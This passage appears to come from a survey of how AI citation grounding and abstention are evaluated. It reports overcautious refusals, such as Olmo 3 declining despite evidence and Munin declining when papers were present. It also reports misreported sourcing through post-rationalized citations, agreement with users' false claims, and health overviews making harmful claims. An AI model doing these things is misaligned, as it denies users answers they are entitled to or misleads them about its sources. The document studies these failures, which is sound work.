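Evaluators usually make such passages by editing. *GaRAGe* (Sorodoc, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) instead uses real search results, which can lack the answer in less obvious ways. The benchmark has 2,366 questions and more than 35,000 passages from the web and from collections such as company filings and the emails of Enron, a bankrupt energy company. Professional annotators judged every passage and labelled about 27% irrelevant and 8% outdated. They also found that the passages for 427 questions were not good enough to answer from.

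These labels allow a stricter version of the FACTS score, in which only the relevant passages count as support. Gemini 1.5 Flash scored 70.5% when any passage counted and 59.4% when only relevant ones did. Amazon's Nova Pro had the best strict score, 60.7%. Sorodoc and colleagues work for Amazon, and they used GPT-4o as the judge.

The models were worse at declining to answer. On the 427 questions without adequate evidence, GPT-4o declined most often, but only 31.1% of the time. All these models date from 2024, so the figures are a poor guide to current models.

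### Why false refusals have to count

A model that declined every question would score 100% on those 427 questions and be useless. An evaluator therefore also has to measure false refusals, where the model declines although the sources contain the answer. GPT-4o's published rates imply roughly these counts:

| GPT-4o's response | Passages contain the answer | Passages do not contain the answer |
|---|---|---|
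| Answered | 1,894 | 294 |
| Declined | 45 | 133 |

GPT-4o's main failing was that it gave 294 answers without enough evidence. It was rarely too cautious, declining only 2.3% of the questions it could have answered from the passages. Accuracy would hide this failing, as it did with the judges, because a model that never declined would make the right decision about whether to answer 82% of the time, compared with 86% for GPT-4o.

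The table shows only whether a model answered. Some of the 1,894 answers were probably wrong, so an evaluator also has to score their content.

### Asking the same question with and without the evidence

In GaRAGe, the questions that models should decline differ from the ones they should answer, and may be harder in other ways. Zhang, Peng and colleagues avoid this problem by asking each question twice, once with a passage that contains the answer and once with a nearly identical passage that has the key information removed, replaced or blurred. A model passes a pair only if it answers correctly with the evidence and declines without it. The table gives averages over four sets of questions, including the altered-fact set.

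| Model | Answered without the evidence | Declined despite the evidence | Passed the pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 9B, with reasoning | 17% | 9% | 64% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 23% | 7% | 58% |
| Qwen3.6 27B, without reasoning | 28% | 6% | 55% |
| Qwen3.6 27B, with reasoning | 57% | 2% | 34% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 12% | 48% | 32% |

The last two models have similar pair scores for opposite reasons. Qwen3.6 with reasoning answers too readily, and Olmo 3 7B declines too readily. Like Qwen3.6, 35 of the 39 models were clearly more likely to answer without evidence than to decline despite having it. Some of the answers they gave without evidence were correct, which suggests that the models drew on memory.

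Zhang, Peng and colleagues suggest that training may be partly responsible, because it often rewards correct answers and treats declining as a failure. Written reasoning also seems to make the problem worse. Of the twelve Qwen models tested with and without it, ten answered without evidence more often when they used it, although Qwen3.5 9B improved. Fischer, Meiler and Elgeti (2026), in *MuninAI*, cite a similar result from the AbstentionBench benchmark, where training models to reason more made their abstention about 24% worse.

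A test's answerable and unanswerable questions should come from the same type of dataset. Otherwise, a model could score well by recognising the type of question instead of checking the evidence. Zhang, Peng and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on answerable questions from one type of dataset, which required facts from a single passage, and unanswerable questions from another, which required several facts. Afterwards, the model declined 96% of the multi-fact questions even when the evidence was there, and answered 83% of the single-passage questions when it was missing. It had apparently learned to rely on the type of question. Training on matched pairs reduced these figures to 11% and 14%.

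### When missing information means "no"

Models should not always abstain when a source is silent. We can infer that someone missing from a passenger list was not a passenger only if the list is complete. Pham and colleagues' rule against overreaching claims, which we applied to the Velmar Bridge, assumes that the passages are incomplete. If passage 2 had said that it listed every closure, a reader could conclude that there were no others.

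Belardinelli, Corradini and Leonesi (2026), in *ClosureBench*, test whether models follow a stated rule about completeness. In one example, a software service needs to pass its tests and get approval before anyone may deploy it. The record says that it passed the tests but doesn't mention approval. The prompt then gives one of three rules:

- Nothing in the record is complete, so missing facts are unknown.
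- The whole record is complete, so missing facts are false.
- Only certain kinds of fact are complete, so a missing fact is false if it is one of those kinds and unknown otherwise.

The benchmark applies all three rules to each of 320 scenarios, for 960 questions. In 192 core scenarios, the correct answer depends on the rule. In the rest, the record determines the answer whichever rule applies. DeepSeek V4 Pro answered 93.6% of all the questions correctly, but it got all three versions right in only 77.4% of the core scenarios. One fixed strategy that Belardinelli and colleagues used for comparison scored 90% overall and 0% on the core scenarios, so the overall score is a poor measure of whether a model follows the rule.

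DeepSeek V4 Pro was too cautious. When the source was complete for only certain kinds of fact, the model correctly replied "unknown" every time the missing fact was of another kind. If the source was complete for that kind of fact, the correct answer was "false", but the model gave it only 62% of the time. When it instead had to approve a request, deny it or ask for more information, it asked in 22% of the cases where the rule for missing facts called for a denial. An abstention test that counted every "I don't know" as safe would miss these errors.

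Llama 4 Maverick got 99.3% of the core scenarios right, so the task is possible. But the scenarios are short and come from templates, and real documents are rarely so explicit about what they leave out.

### Papers that don't exist or are missing from the collection

A system that searches for its own evidence also has to detect when the search has failed. Fischer and colleagues tested this with Munin, an open-source assistant that answers questions from a research group's collection of papers. They ran it with three open models and used two tests.

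The first test used 100 questions about papers that don't exist. Eighty gave a false DOI, the standard identifier for a published paper, and the other 20 gave a made-up paper's title and main claim. With web search on, Munin correctly refused all 100 when it used Qwen3.8 27B and 98 when it used Qwen3.6 35B. With gpt-oss-20b it clearly refused 72, but 20 of the other 28 responses were empty. None of the 300 responses cited a paper in the local collection as if it were the missing one. That count covers only local papers, so it doesn't rule out other invented details.

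In the second test, Fischer and colleagues asked 50 questions about real papers, then removed those papers from the collection and asked again. They turned web access off so that Munin could not find the papers elsewhere. Here are the results for the same three models:

| Model | Declined, paper present | Declined, paper removed | Correct with the paper, then declined without it |
|---|---|---|---|
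| Qwen3.6 35B | 30% | 86% | 28 of 32 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 42% | 92% | 24 of 27 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 34% | 80% | 16 of 20 |

The last column shows that removing a paper usually changed a correct answer into a refusal, as it should. But Munin also declined to answer between 30% and 42% of the questions when the paper was in the collection. The search may have missed the paper, or the model may have received the right passage and been too cautious. An evaluator has to record which passages the model received to distinguish between the two.

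## Does a correct citation show that the model used the source?

A model asked for the capital of Germany can answer "Berlin" from memory and then cite a document that supports the answer. Wallat and colleagues call this post-rationalization. Systems that search for sources only after writing an answer do this by design. Post-rationalization is harder to spot when the passages are in the prompt and the model cites them as it writes, because readers naturally assume that each citation shows where the claim came from.

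Support scores cannot detect post-rationalization because the judge only compares the answer with the evidence. A model that post-rationalizes may even score well, because it chooses passages that agree with what it has already written.

A low support score is not evidence that the model answered from memory, either. *DS@GT ARC at LongEval* (2026), which describes several systems for answering scientific questions, gives GPT-5.5 a "citation faithfulness" score of 0.417 and concludes that the model relied mostly on knowledge from training. But the metric appears to measure support, and a model that read a passage and misreported it would also score badly.

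### The planting test

To learn about source use, an evaluator has to change the evidence and see what happens. Wallat and colleagues reasoned that adding irrelevant text should not move a faithful citation if the answer stays the same. They tested Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model that the company Cohere trained to answer with citations, on questions that Wikipedia can answer:

1. The model answers a question from five passages and cites them.
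2. The evaluator copies a short cited statement from the answer, such as "Emperor penguin", to the end of another passage.
3. The model answers the question again with the altered passage in the prompt.
4. The evaluator checks whether the model now cites the altered passage for that statement.

Two or three words without context are not evidence for anything, so Wallat and colleagues treated a citation to the altered passage as a sign of post-rationalization. They tried three places for the planted words:

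| Passage that received the words | Test cases | Model cited it |
|---|---|---|
| Random passage | 1,344 | 12% |
| Passage the model judged relevant but did not cite | 702 | 57% |
| Passage the model cited for something else | 829 | 55% |

The paper's summary says that "up to 57%" of citations lack faithfulness, but the experiment measured something narrower. The percentages apparently cover only cases where the original statement reappeared in the new answer, which happened 63% to 70% of the time. The 12%, for example, is 116 of 936 cases, not of all 1,344. The 57% is therefore the share of reappearing statements for which one model cited a relevant passage it had previously left out, after the evaluators had inserted the statement into that passage. Command R+ can cite several passages at once, so in some of these cases it may have kept its original citation and added another.

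None of this measures the share of ordinary citations that a model attaches after the fact, but *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) repeats the 57% figure as a rate for "current attributed RAG systems".

### A controlled reproduction

Khan and Bhuyan repeated the test on a much smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and on three search agents that other researchers had trained from it. They gave all four models the same five passages for each question. They then took the four consecutive words with the most characters in each claim and copied them into a passage the answer had not cited. Because they required exactly one citation per sentence, a model could cite the altered passage only by dropping its original citation.

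One question asks who plays the Joker in *Batman: The Dark Knight*. Qwen answered "Heath Ledger" and cited passage 1, from an article about the actor that names both the role and the film. Khan and Bhuyan then added the words "Heath Ledger plays the" to passage 4, a plot summary of a Batman television episode. Qwen gave the same answer but cited passage 4 instead, although passage 1 was still in the prompt.

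The table shows how often citations moved to the planted passage:

| Question set | Qwen2.5-7B | Search-R1 | ReSearch | R-Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 14.0% (52 of 371) | 12.8% | 14.1% | 14.7% |
| QAMPARI | 9.1% (29 of 319) | 13.4% | 7.5% | 12.2% |
| HAGRID | 14.8% (64 of 433) | 13.8% | 13.6% | 18.6% |
| RAGTruth | 2.9% (25 of 864) | 4.1% | 3.6% | 5.9% |

The first three datasets use Wikipedia, and RAGTruth uses other web text. Qwen's rate is five times as high on HAGRID as on RAGTruth, so no single rate describes the model across datasets.

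All these rates are far below 57%, partly because Khan and Bhuyan counted every claim, whether or not the model repeated the original words. If Command R+ never cited the planted passage in the cases that Wallat and colleagues left out, its rate over all cases would be 36% to 40%. The different model and the one-citation rule may explain much of the remaining gap.

The three agents had learned to search by reinforcement learning that rewarded correct final answers, but this training did not detectably improve their citations. In twelve comparisons with Qwen, the only statistically significant difference was that R-Search did three points worse on RAGTruth. The study would probably have detected a change of seven points or more, but it could have missed a fall from 14% to 10%.

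The conditions were also unfamiliar to the agents, which had learned to run their own searches but here had to use fixed passages. Search-R1 declined to answer 52% of the QAMPARI questions, compared with 37% for Qwen. The result may not hold for agents that search for themselves, or for larger models.

### The no-planting control

A model might cite the altered passage even without the planted words. To allow for this, Khan and Bhuyan subtract a control:

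attributable rate = share citing the passage with the words planted − share citing it without them

The design of the main version of the test guarantees that the control is zero. Khan and Bhuyan chose a passage that the model's original answer did not cite. Deleting the four words restores the original prompt, and the model's settings make it give the same answer to the same prompt, so it again does not cite the passage.

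The control matters much more when the words go into a passage that the answer already cites for another sentence. If any citation to that passage counts, Qwen appears to follow the planted words in 79% to 90% of cases, depending on the question set. But the rate without the planted words is 100%, because Khan and Bhuyan chose passages that were already cited. The attributable rate is therefore between −10 and −21 points, and the high raw rate results from how they chose the cases.

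If we count only the citation for the claim itself, the attributable rates are 11% to 20%, but only RAGTruth has enough questions for a reliable estimate. Wallat and colleagues got their 55% figure from a similar version of the test. They describe looking specifically for citations to the planted statement, so the same flaw may not affect their result.

### What a moved citation shows

When a citation moves, it shows that matching words influence which passage the model cites. The new citation in the Heath Ledger example is plainly bad, but that doesn't show whether the original was unfaithful.

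Qwen may have taken the answer from the article about Ledger and then used matching words to decide which passage number to write. In that case the original citation was to the right source, even though the method for choosing it was fragile. Or Qwen may have generated the answer from its training and then used matching words to find a passage for it. The citation would move in either case, so the test does not distinguish between them.

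Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge another possible explanation. Their prompt told the model to answer only from the passages, and planting put the claim's words in passage 4, so the model may have been following the instruction, if clumsily, when it cited that passage. They did not check by hand how often this explanation fits. They also always planted the words at the end of the passage, so a preference for text in that position could have affected the results.

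The test can also miss post-rationalization. A model that answers from memory and then chooses a passage by its meaning would still cite the Ledger article and pass. Qwen's true rate of post-rationalization could therefore be higher or lower than 14%.

Research on model internals gives some evidence that answering and citing can be separate processes. In *How Do LLMs Cite?*, Van Dort and Heuss (2026) gave Llama 3.1 8B each question twice, once with a supporting document and once with an irrelevant one. They then copied internal signals from one run into the other to find which ones made the model more likely to cite. The decision to cite depended heavily on whether a name in the question, such as "Uganda" in a question about its capital, also appeared in the document. The model's internal representation of the answer mattered less than they had expected.

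When Llama failed to cite a supporting document, van Dort and Heuss strengthened the relevant components by 20%, which restored more than 90% of the missing citations and hardly changed the answers. But they studied one small model, and because they did not trace how it produced its answers, they could not tell whether it had used the document.

### Changing a fact in the passage

An altered-fact test gives more direct evidence. In *Cited but Unused*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) replaced a value, such as a date, everywhere it appeared in the passages, including the titles, and asked the question again. If a model repeated the original value, they attributed the claim to memory. By this measure, memory accounted for 1.2% of claims from the smallest Qwen2.5 model, 13.3% from the 14-billion-parameter version, and 15.7% from Llama 3.1 8B. In the four largest models tested, 89% to 100% of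 the claims from memory had a citation.

The rate depended on the size of the change. For Qwen2.5 7B, it was 4.6% when the new date was two to five years away from the true one and 16.3% when it was 120 to 200 years away. A model that rejects an absurd date may still have relied on the passage when the date was correct. A model can also rely on the passage for a fact it already knows. Qwen2.5 7B could state the value without any passages for 220 claims, but it followed the altered passage for 191 of them.

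Abbas and colleagues also found that automatic entailment classifiers could not identify which claims the model had made from memory. They attribute this to post-rationalization, in which a model answers from memory and then chooses a passage that agrees with its answer. That explains why support checks fail with ordinary documents, but not why they failed in this experiment, where the edits had removed the original value from every passage. A careful judge would have rejected these citations, but the classifiers missed the contradiction.

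### Removing a passage

Another approach is to remove a passage and see whether the answer changes. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, measure the change in the probability that the model would write a statement *R*. For a question *Q* and supplied text *C*, the effect of removing some sentences *S* is:

effect = log *p*(*R* | *C*, *Q*) − log *p*(*R* | *C* without *S*, *Q*)

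If the removal lowers the probability from 0.8 to 0.2, the effect is log 4, or about 1.39. If the probability stays the same, the effect is zero.

Removing every sentence in turn is slow when the text is long. ContextCite instead removes a random selection of about half the sentences, records the probability *f* of the original statement, and repeats this with other selections. It then fits a simple formula to the results:

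log(*f* / (1 − *f*)) ≈ *b* + *w*₁*v*₁ + *w*₂*v*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*v*ₙ

Here *v*ᵢ is 1 if sentence *i* stayed in and 0 if not, *b* is a constant, and the weight *w*ᵢ is the sentence's score. The fitting method sets most weights to zero, because a statement usually depends on only a few sentences. In one example, 32 repetitions were enough for a text of 98 sentences.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues compared ContextCite with several other methods of ranking sentences, including one based on the model's attention weights. Removing ContextCite's top-ranked sentences generally lowered the statement's probability at least as much as removing those the other methods ranked highest. When the text contained a hidden malicious instruction, ContextCite ranked it as the most influential sentence more than 95% of the time. This case is fairly easy because a successful instruction has a large effect and appears in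 only one place.

Faizan and Alharthi (2026), in *ProvenAI*, remove whole documents. Their software could not read the model's probabilities, so they compare the words and citations in the answers before and after:

answer change = 1 − (words in both answers ÷ distinct words in either answer)

citation change = 1 − (citations in both answers ÷ distinct citations in either answer)

influence = 0.8 × answer change + 0.2 × citation change

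ProvenAI labels a cited document "used" if its influence reaches a threshold, usually the median for that question, and a "hallucinated citation" otherwise. On 7,405 questions, a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model answered 53.5% correctly and scored 71.6% for citing the documents that the benchmark marks as relevant, but neither number measures whether the model used those documents. Measuring influence by removing documents would have taken about ten times as much computation, so Faizan and Alharthi switched that step off for this run. Their evidence about influence comes from one worked example.

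The question in the example is whether the filmmakers Scott Derrickson and Ed Wood had the same nationality. The model answered correctly and cited the right two of the ten documents. ProvenAI labelled one of them "used" and the other a "hallucinated citation", and it labelled seven of the eight uncited documents influential. Faizan and Alharthi call this mismatch a "citation-influence gap".

The reported scores make this hard to accept. The average influence of the ten documents was 0.97, and no score can exceed 1, so the lowest must have been at least about 0.7. The supposedly hallucinated citation therefore had a large measured influence, even though it fell below the threshold. Scores this high for every document suggest that the model reworded its answer whenever the prompt changed. The formula counts such rewording as a change in the answer. For example, "It opened in 1994" and "The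 bridge opened in 1994" state the same fact about the Velmar Bridge, but the formula gives an answer change of 0.5.

### Repeated facts and remembered facts

Removal tests also fail when several passages contain the same fact. Suppose a third passage about the Velmar Bridge repeats the statement in passage 1 that it opened in 1994. Removing either passage leaves the date in the other, so the answer stays the same and neither passage appears to matter. But the bridge is invented, so the model could have got the date only from the passages.

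Yuan, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *One Fact, Many Places*, measured this problem in long documents with charts and tables. In one benchmark, about a fifth of the questions had a copy of a required fact outside the location that the benchmark marks as evidence. They took questions with such copies and covered first the marked location, then every copy they had found. The percentages are for questions the model had answered correctly with nothing covered:

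| Model | Still correct, marked location covered | Still correct, all known copies covered |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 93.8% | 53.1% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 86.2% | 31.0% |
| InternVL3 8B | 76.9% | 30.8% |
| Qwen3 4B (text only) | 76.0% | 20.0% |

Depending on the model, 41% to 56% of the correct answers stayed correct when only the marked location was covered but became wrong when all the copies were covered. Removing a single passage would not have shown that these answers depended on the document. The samples are small, at 25 to 32 questions per model. When Yuan and colleagues ran ContextCite on the same material, it divided the credit among the copies, and the marked text got about a third of its usual score. Even covering every copy shows that the model needed the fact, but not which copy it read.

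Memory causes a similar problem. If a model already knows a fact, removing the passage that states it may hardly change the answer, even if the model took the fact from that passage the first time. A low score for a supporting passage therefore shows only that the model could have given much the same answer without it, though Cohen-Wang and colleagues interpret such a score as a sign that the model did not rely on the passage. When Abbas and colleagues tried ContextCite on claims from Qwen2.5 7B, it did no better than chance at telling whether a claim came from memory or from the passages.

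Invented documents that state each fact only once avoid both problems, because the model can't find the fact in another passage or recall it from training. But the same model may behave differently with well-known facts.

### When source use matters

For a reader who will open the source, it is usually enough that the source supports the answer. For example, a tenant who asks about the notice period and finds it in the cited clause can rely on the lease, however the model arrived at the answer.

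Whether the model used the source matters more when someone wants to predict how the system will handle new documents. Suppose a health service tests an assistant on current dosing guidelines, and every cited passage supports the claim it is cited for. If the model was answering from memory, it may keep giving the old dose after the guidelines change, and no one could tell this from the earlier citation scores.

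Whether the model used the source also matters when a reader treats several citations as representative of the evidence. A model that searches for passages to support an answer it already has may leave out passages that contradict it. Each citation could then support its claim even though most of the collection contradicts the answer.

People affected by a decision may want to know what it was based on. *The Deterministic Horizon* proposes that when a compliance assistant cites a paragraph for a ruling, the citation is valid only if removing that paragraph changes the ruling. This test is too strict when two paragraphs independently require the same ruling, because removing only one of them doesn't change it.

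Van Dort and Heuss argue that source use is especially important in medicine and law, where many readers cannot assess the documents themselves. These readers have to trust the citation more than others do. But a model can use a passage and still misread it, so they also need someone to check that the passage supports the claim.

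## Are grounded answers more likely to be true?

A medical page can be wrong about a drug, so an answer it supports can be wrong too. Support from a source establishes an answer's truth only if the source is true, current and relevant to the question, and the answer doesn't quote it selectively.

### How a supported claim can be false

Any of these conditions can fail while the claim keeps its support:

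- The source may be false, like Thomas Germain's web page about the hot-dog contest that never happened.
- The source may be out of date. A model that reads a 2021 notice about the Velmar Bridge could answer that the bridge is closed, years after it reopened.
- The source may be about something else. A leaflet with the adult dose of a medicine supports "The dose is 500 mg", which could be dangerously wrong for a child.
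- The answer may use only part of the source. *Network-based Spatial Context Retrieval for Open-weight LLMs* gave models a briefing about a spot in Hanoi's Old Quarter with 7,131 residents, or about 40,500 per square kilometre. It came with a general warning that resident numbers can be low in commercial areas. When a user asserted that hardly anyone lived there, models repeated the warning as if it described this neighbourhood and ignored the figures that refuted it.

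A judge who reads the whole briefing will reject the Hanoi answer, but one who sees only the quoted warning might accept it.

Even with perfect sources, grounding raises accuracy only if the claims it replaces were less reliable. Let *s* be the share of claims with support, *t* the share of supported claims that are true, and *u* the share of unsupported claims that are true. Then:

share of claims that are true = *s* × *t* + (1 − *s*) × *u*

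Suppose 95% of a model's supported claims and 60% of its unsupported ones are true. Increasing the share of supported claims from 50% to 90% then raises accuracy from 77.5% to 91.5%. But if the model's memory is good enough that 93% of its unsupported claims are true, the same increase raises accuracy by less than one percentage point.

### What documents add when memory cannot help

The case for grounding is therefore strongest where the model can't know the answer without the sources. Choi, Hwang and colleagues tested models in this situation with RetailBridge, which is built from simulated sales, reviews and customer inquiries (*Toward Agentic Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Enterprise Retail Workflows over Heterogeneous Data Sources*, 2026). Ten models each answered 1,680 questions about the records. One judge compared the answers with the correct ones, and another checked whether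 the retrieved evidence supported every claim.

| | Correct | Wrong | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supported by the retrieved evidence | 7,057 | 4,145 | 63.0% |
| Not supported | 148 | 5,450 | 2.6% |

Unsupported answers were almost never right, since the sales figures were invented and could rarely be guessed. The accuracy gap between supported and unsupported answers doesn't measure the effect of support alone, because a system that finds the right record will usually give an answer that is both supported and correct.

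More than a third of the supported answers were wrong. For example, one question asks for the average product rating of the seller who broadcast a particular can of mixed vegetables. A system that picks the wrong seller can report that seller's rating accurately, so the record it retrieved fully supports a wrong answer. When Choi and colleagues gave their system the right evidence for every step, it answered 97% to 99% of the questions correctly, so most of the supported but wrong answers probably came from irrelevant records rather than misreading.

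Grounding also lets readers check an answer, even when it doesn't make the answer more accurate. A false claim is easier to investigate with a citation because readers can see who made it and when, but this only helps if they open the source.

### Google's AI Overviews on health questions

Health questions are a harder case, because models can answer many medical questions without sources and the web contains both good and bad advice. *Does the Citation Matter?* (Agnoli, Barna and colleagues, 2026) tested Google's AI Overviews, the short answers with citations that appear above its search results. It cites earlier research in which users rarely checked an overview against its sources.

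In mid-September 2026, the researchers, at Northwestern University, sent Google 3,611 questions from HealthBench, OpenAI's collection of realistic health conversations. Google returned an overview for 3,481 of them. Physicians had already written a scoring rubric for each question. A rubric might add seven points for explaining that antibiotics don't treat viral infections, or subtract eight for recommending a double dose of warfarin, a blood thinner, after a missed one. GPT-4.1 scored the overviews on 41,180 such criteria. In a separate check, it agreed with physicians slightly better than they agreed with one another.

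The researchers measured grounding with HallOumi, an open classifier from the company Oumi. They treated each paragraph or bullet point as one statement and compared its sentences with the pages Google cited for it. A statement passed if at least half of its factual sentences had support, a more lenient rule than the all-or-nothing one in FACTS.

| Statements in the overviews | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
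| Cited and supported | 5,735 | 23.8% |
| Cited but not supported | 6,440 | 26.8% |
| Factual, with no citation | 4,996 | 20.8% |
| Cited, but undecided because a page was unreadable | 2,618 | 10.9% |
| Headings and conversational text | 4,271 | 17.8% |

Of the 12,175 cited statements that HallOumi could score, 47.1% were supported. In one unsupported case, a parent asked whether to call a doctor after a child bumped their head. The overview advised keeping the child awake, but none of the cited pages gave that advice.

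HallOumi agreed with human coders on 81 of 100 statements, and in 16 of the 19 disagreements the human found support that HallOumi had missed. Agnoli and colleagues used the screening-test formula to correct for HallOumi's errors and estimate that 56.7% of the scorable statements had support, with a 95% confidence interval of 45.3% to 68.6%. That leaves about 43% unsupported, far more than the 11% that *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026) found with simpler questions and a different judge.

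The overviews earned 54.2% of the available points for accuracy and 21.6% for completeness. Of the accuracy points they lost, 89% were for leaving out something the physicians wanted and only 11% were for stating something wrong, so the accuracy score doesn't mean that almost half of the statements were false. False statements were still common enough to worry about. For 2,065 questions, the rubric listed a specific inaccurate or potentially harmful claim to avoid, and 22.2% of the overviews made at least one such claim.

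Agnoli and colleagues then tested whether overviews with better support scored higher, using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two measures put everything in the same order and 0 when their orders are unrelated. Across 2,973 overviews, the correlation between support and the combined score for accuracy and completeness was 0.01, with a 95% confidence interval of −0.02 to 0.05. For accuracy alone, it was also 0.01. Overviews without citations did about as well as those with citations, with 40.4% of the combined points compared with 39.2% for those with citations.

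They suggest three explanations. The cited pages may be outdated or disagree with medical consensus, the model may rely mostly on memory, or the system may find citations after it has written the answer. They can't tell from their study which of these explanations are correct.

### How much can a correlation of 0.01 rule out?

Other tests have found a clear relationship between support and correctness. The correlation is 0.57 in the RetailBridge counts and 0.45 in a 2023 study of question answering cited in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026). Could a relationship that strong exist in the health overviews without showing up in the results?

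Errors in measurement are one way to lose it. If the errors in the two scores are unrelated to each other, then roughly:

measured correlation = true correlation × *a* × *b*

Here *a* is the correlation between measured support and real support, and *b* is the same for the rubric scores. Based on the 100 statements that people checked, *a* is about 0.63. Nobody has published a figure for *b*, but if it is also 0.63, a true correlation of 0.45 would appear as about 0.18. That is well above the top of the reported interval, 0.05, which would correspond to a true correlation of about 0.13. Noise could therefore easily hide a weak relationship, but probably not a strong one.

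That calculation assumes that the support rate measures the right thing, but the rate covers only cited statements that HallOumi could score, about four per overview. An overview with one supported statement and five uncited ones would get a perfect support rate.

The rubrics are a bigger problem because they also deduct points for missing advice. Grounding can prevent false statements, but it can't add advice that the sources lack or that the model left out. The overviews lost about 46% of the accuracy points, and only 11% of that loss came from stated errors. Removing every false statement would have raised the average accuracy score by only about five points, so even a large effect of grounding on false statements might barely change the score.

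A fairer test would check whether poorly supported overviews were more likely to make the specific claims that physicians had warned against. Agnoli and colleagues have released their data, so other researchers could run this test without collecting more.

The model's memory could also produce the null result. If Gemini, the model behind the overviews, already knows most of the relevant medicine, its unsupported statements may be true nearly as often as its supported ones. Webb, whose company Oumi makes HallOumi, reports a result consistent with this in *Oumi's Study Finds 50% of AI Overviews Untrustworthy* (2026). On 158 short factual questions, the share of overviews that gave the correct answer rose from 89% with Gemini 2 to 94% with Gemini 3, while the share that were both correct and fully supported fell from 52% to 38%. Better memory could explain this, but so could longer answers with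 more extra claims to support.

Differences between the questions also complicate the comparison. In the health audit, the simplest questions had both better support and much higher scores than the most complex ones. That difference alone should have created a small positive correlation between support and score. Among short, single-message questions alone, the correlation was still weak, at 0.06, with an interval of 0.01 to 0.12.

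The comparison between cited and uncited overviews is less convincing. Google left out citations for 17.6% of the high-risk questions but only 6.4% of the low-risk ones, and overviews for high-risk questions scored about twice as high on average. This difference in the mix of questions may partly explain why uncited overviews scored about as well as cited ones.

The support rate probably doesn't identify the overviews that physicians would score highly. But the audit is weak evidence about whether supported medical statements are more likely to be true than unsupported ones, because it didn't score individual statements for truth.

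### An experiment that would settle it

Physicians could mark statements as true or false without seeing the citations, while other people check whether the cited sources support the same statements. If 95% of supported statements and 85% of unsupported ones were true, about 140 of each would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Statements from the same overview tend to resemble one another, so a real study would need more statements.

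This would show whether supported answers are more often true, but not whether adding sources makes answers more accurate. To test that, researchers would have to ask the same model the same questions under three conditions: without documents, with current medical guidelines, and with outdated ones. Half of the questions should concern advice that changed after the model's training, and half advice that stayed the same.

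If accurate sources make answers more accurate, current guidelines should improve accuracy most on questions where the advice has changed, and outdated guidelines should lower it where the model would otherwise have answered correctly. If the model mostly ignores the documents, its accuracy should hardly change between conditions. Agnoli and colleagues also call for a comparison of Gemini with and without retrieval. Outsiders can't turn off search in AI Overviews, so they would have to run Gemini directly, and it may behave differently from Google's product.

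### Scoring source and correctness separately

The geographic benchmark with the Hanoi briefing comes close to the first part of this design, because it labels each claim separately for source and correctness. *Network-based Spatial Context Retrieval for Open-weight LLMs* tested 16 configurations of small open models on one location each in Chicago, Paris and Hanoi. The models answered three questions about each place and repeated the exercise ten times. They could add general knowledge where the briefing lacked information. Claude Fable 5.1 labeled the claims, and it agreed with a human about whether a claim was acceptable in 91.6% of a sample.

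The published counts give these error rates for all 16 configurations and some of the individual ones:

| Model | Wrong, claims drawn from the briefing | Wrong, claims from outside it |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 12B, with reasoning | 5.2% of 1,059 | 1.2% of 81 |
| Qwen3 8B, with reasoning | 10.7% of 1,221 | 3.2% of 188 |
| Qwen3 14B, without reasoning | 8.3% of 859 | 15.2% of 178 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 15.2% of 883 | 24.6% of 179 |
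| Llama 3.2 1B | 44.3% of 1,437 | 49.1% of 619 |
| All 16 configurations | 19.3% of 18,001 | 27.0% of 4,094 |

Claims from the briefing have a lower error rate than outside claims in the last row, but much of the gap comes from the two smallest models. They made 38% of all outside claims and only 17% of claims from the briefing, and they were often wrong on both. Without them, the error rates are 15.2% for claims from the briefing and 18.7% for outside claims. Outside claims were wrong more often in eight configurations, less often in seven, and equally often in one. Gemma 4 made so few outside claims that it may have included only those in which it had high confidence.

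The two columns also use different standards. The judge checked claims from the briefing against the briefing, so a claim that repeated an error in it would count as correct. The population figures, for example, are 2021 estimates, although the rest of the data dates from June 2026. The judge checked outside claims against real-world facts and counted unverifiable ones as errors.

The third question about each place contained a false statement by the user, which affected both columns. In Chicago, the user praised the area's supermarkets, although the briefing listed none, so models that agreed were making a false claim from outside the briefing. In Hanoi, models that agreed with the user argued from the briefing's own figures and warning, so their errors went in the other column. The same willingness to agree with the user can therefore look like invention in Chicago and poor reading in Hanoi.

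### Reading a document and recalling facts are different abilities

The FACTS tests make a similar distinction between models. Besides the grounding test, Cheng and colleagues gave 15 models 2,104 short questions to answer from memory. One asks for the boiling point of the chemical triphosgene. Every answer appears in Wikipedia, but the researchers kept only questions that five open models had all got wrong. Another test has 1,884 questions that the models could answer with the help of a search tool. These are some of the scores from late 2025:

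| Model | Grounding | Recall from memory | Search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 69.0% | 76.4% | 83.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 69.9% | 30.7% | 60.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 62.1% | 30.6% | 73.2% |
| GPT-5 mini | 58.3% | 16.0% | 67.9% |
| o3 | 36.2% | 57.1% | 74.8% |
| o4-mini | 29.3% | 20.5% | 66.2% |

A model can be good at grounding and poor at recall, or the reverse. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 26 points higher than o3 on grounding but about 26 points lower on recall. Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash were within a point of each other on grounding but 46 points apart on recall. Across all 15 models, the correlation between the two scores is 0.33, but with so few models, the true figure could be anywhere from slightly negative to strongly positive.

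Recall scores differ partly because some models decline to answer more often. GPT-5 mini declined 67.6% of the recall questions and got about half of the others right. Claude Opus 4.5 declined only 14.0%, so most of its lost points came from wrong answers. The tests also differ in that a recall question has one short answer, while a grounding response can contain many claims and fail because of one.

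Claude Opus 4.5 and o3 scored almost the same when they could search. The search test checks only whether the final answer is correct, so a model can pass by recalling part of the answer and looking up the rest. o3's score of 74.8% is good evidence that it can find correct answers with a search tool, but its sources might not support everything it wrote.

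## How often do answers in deployed products lack support in their sources?

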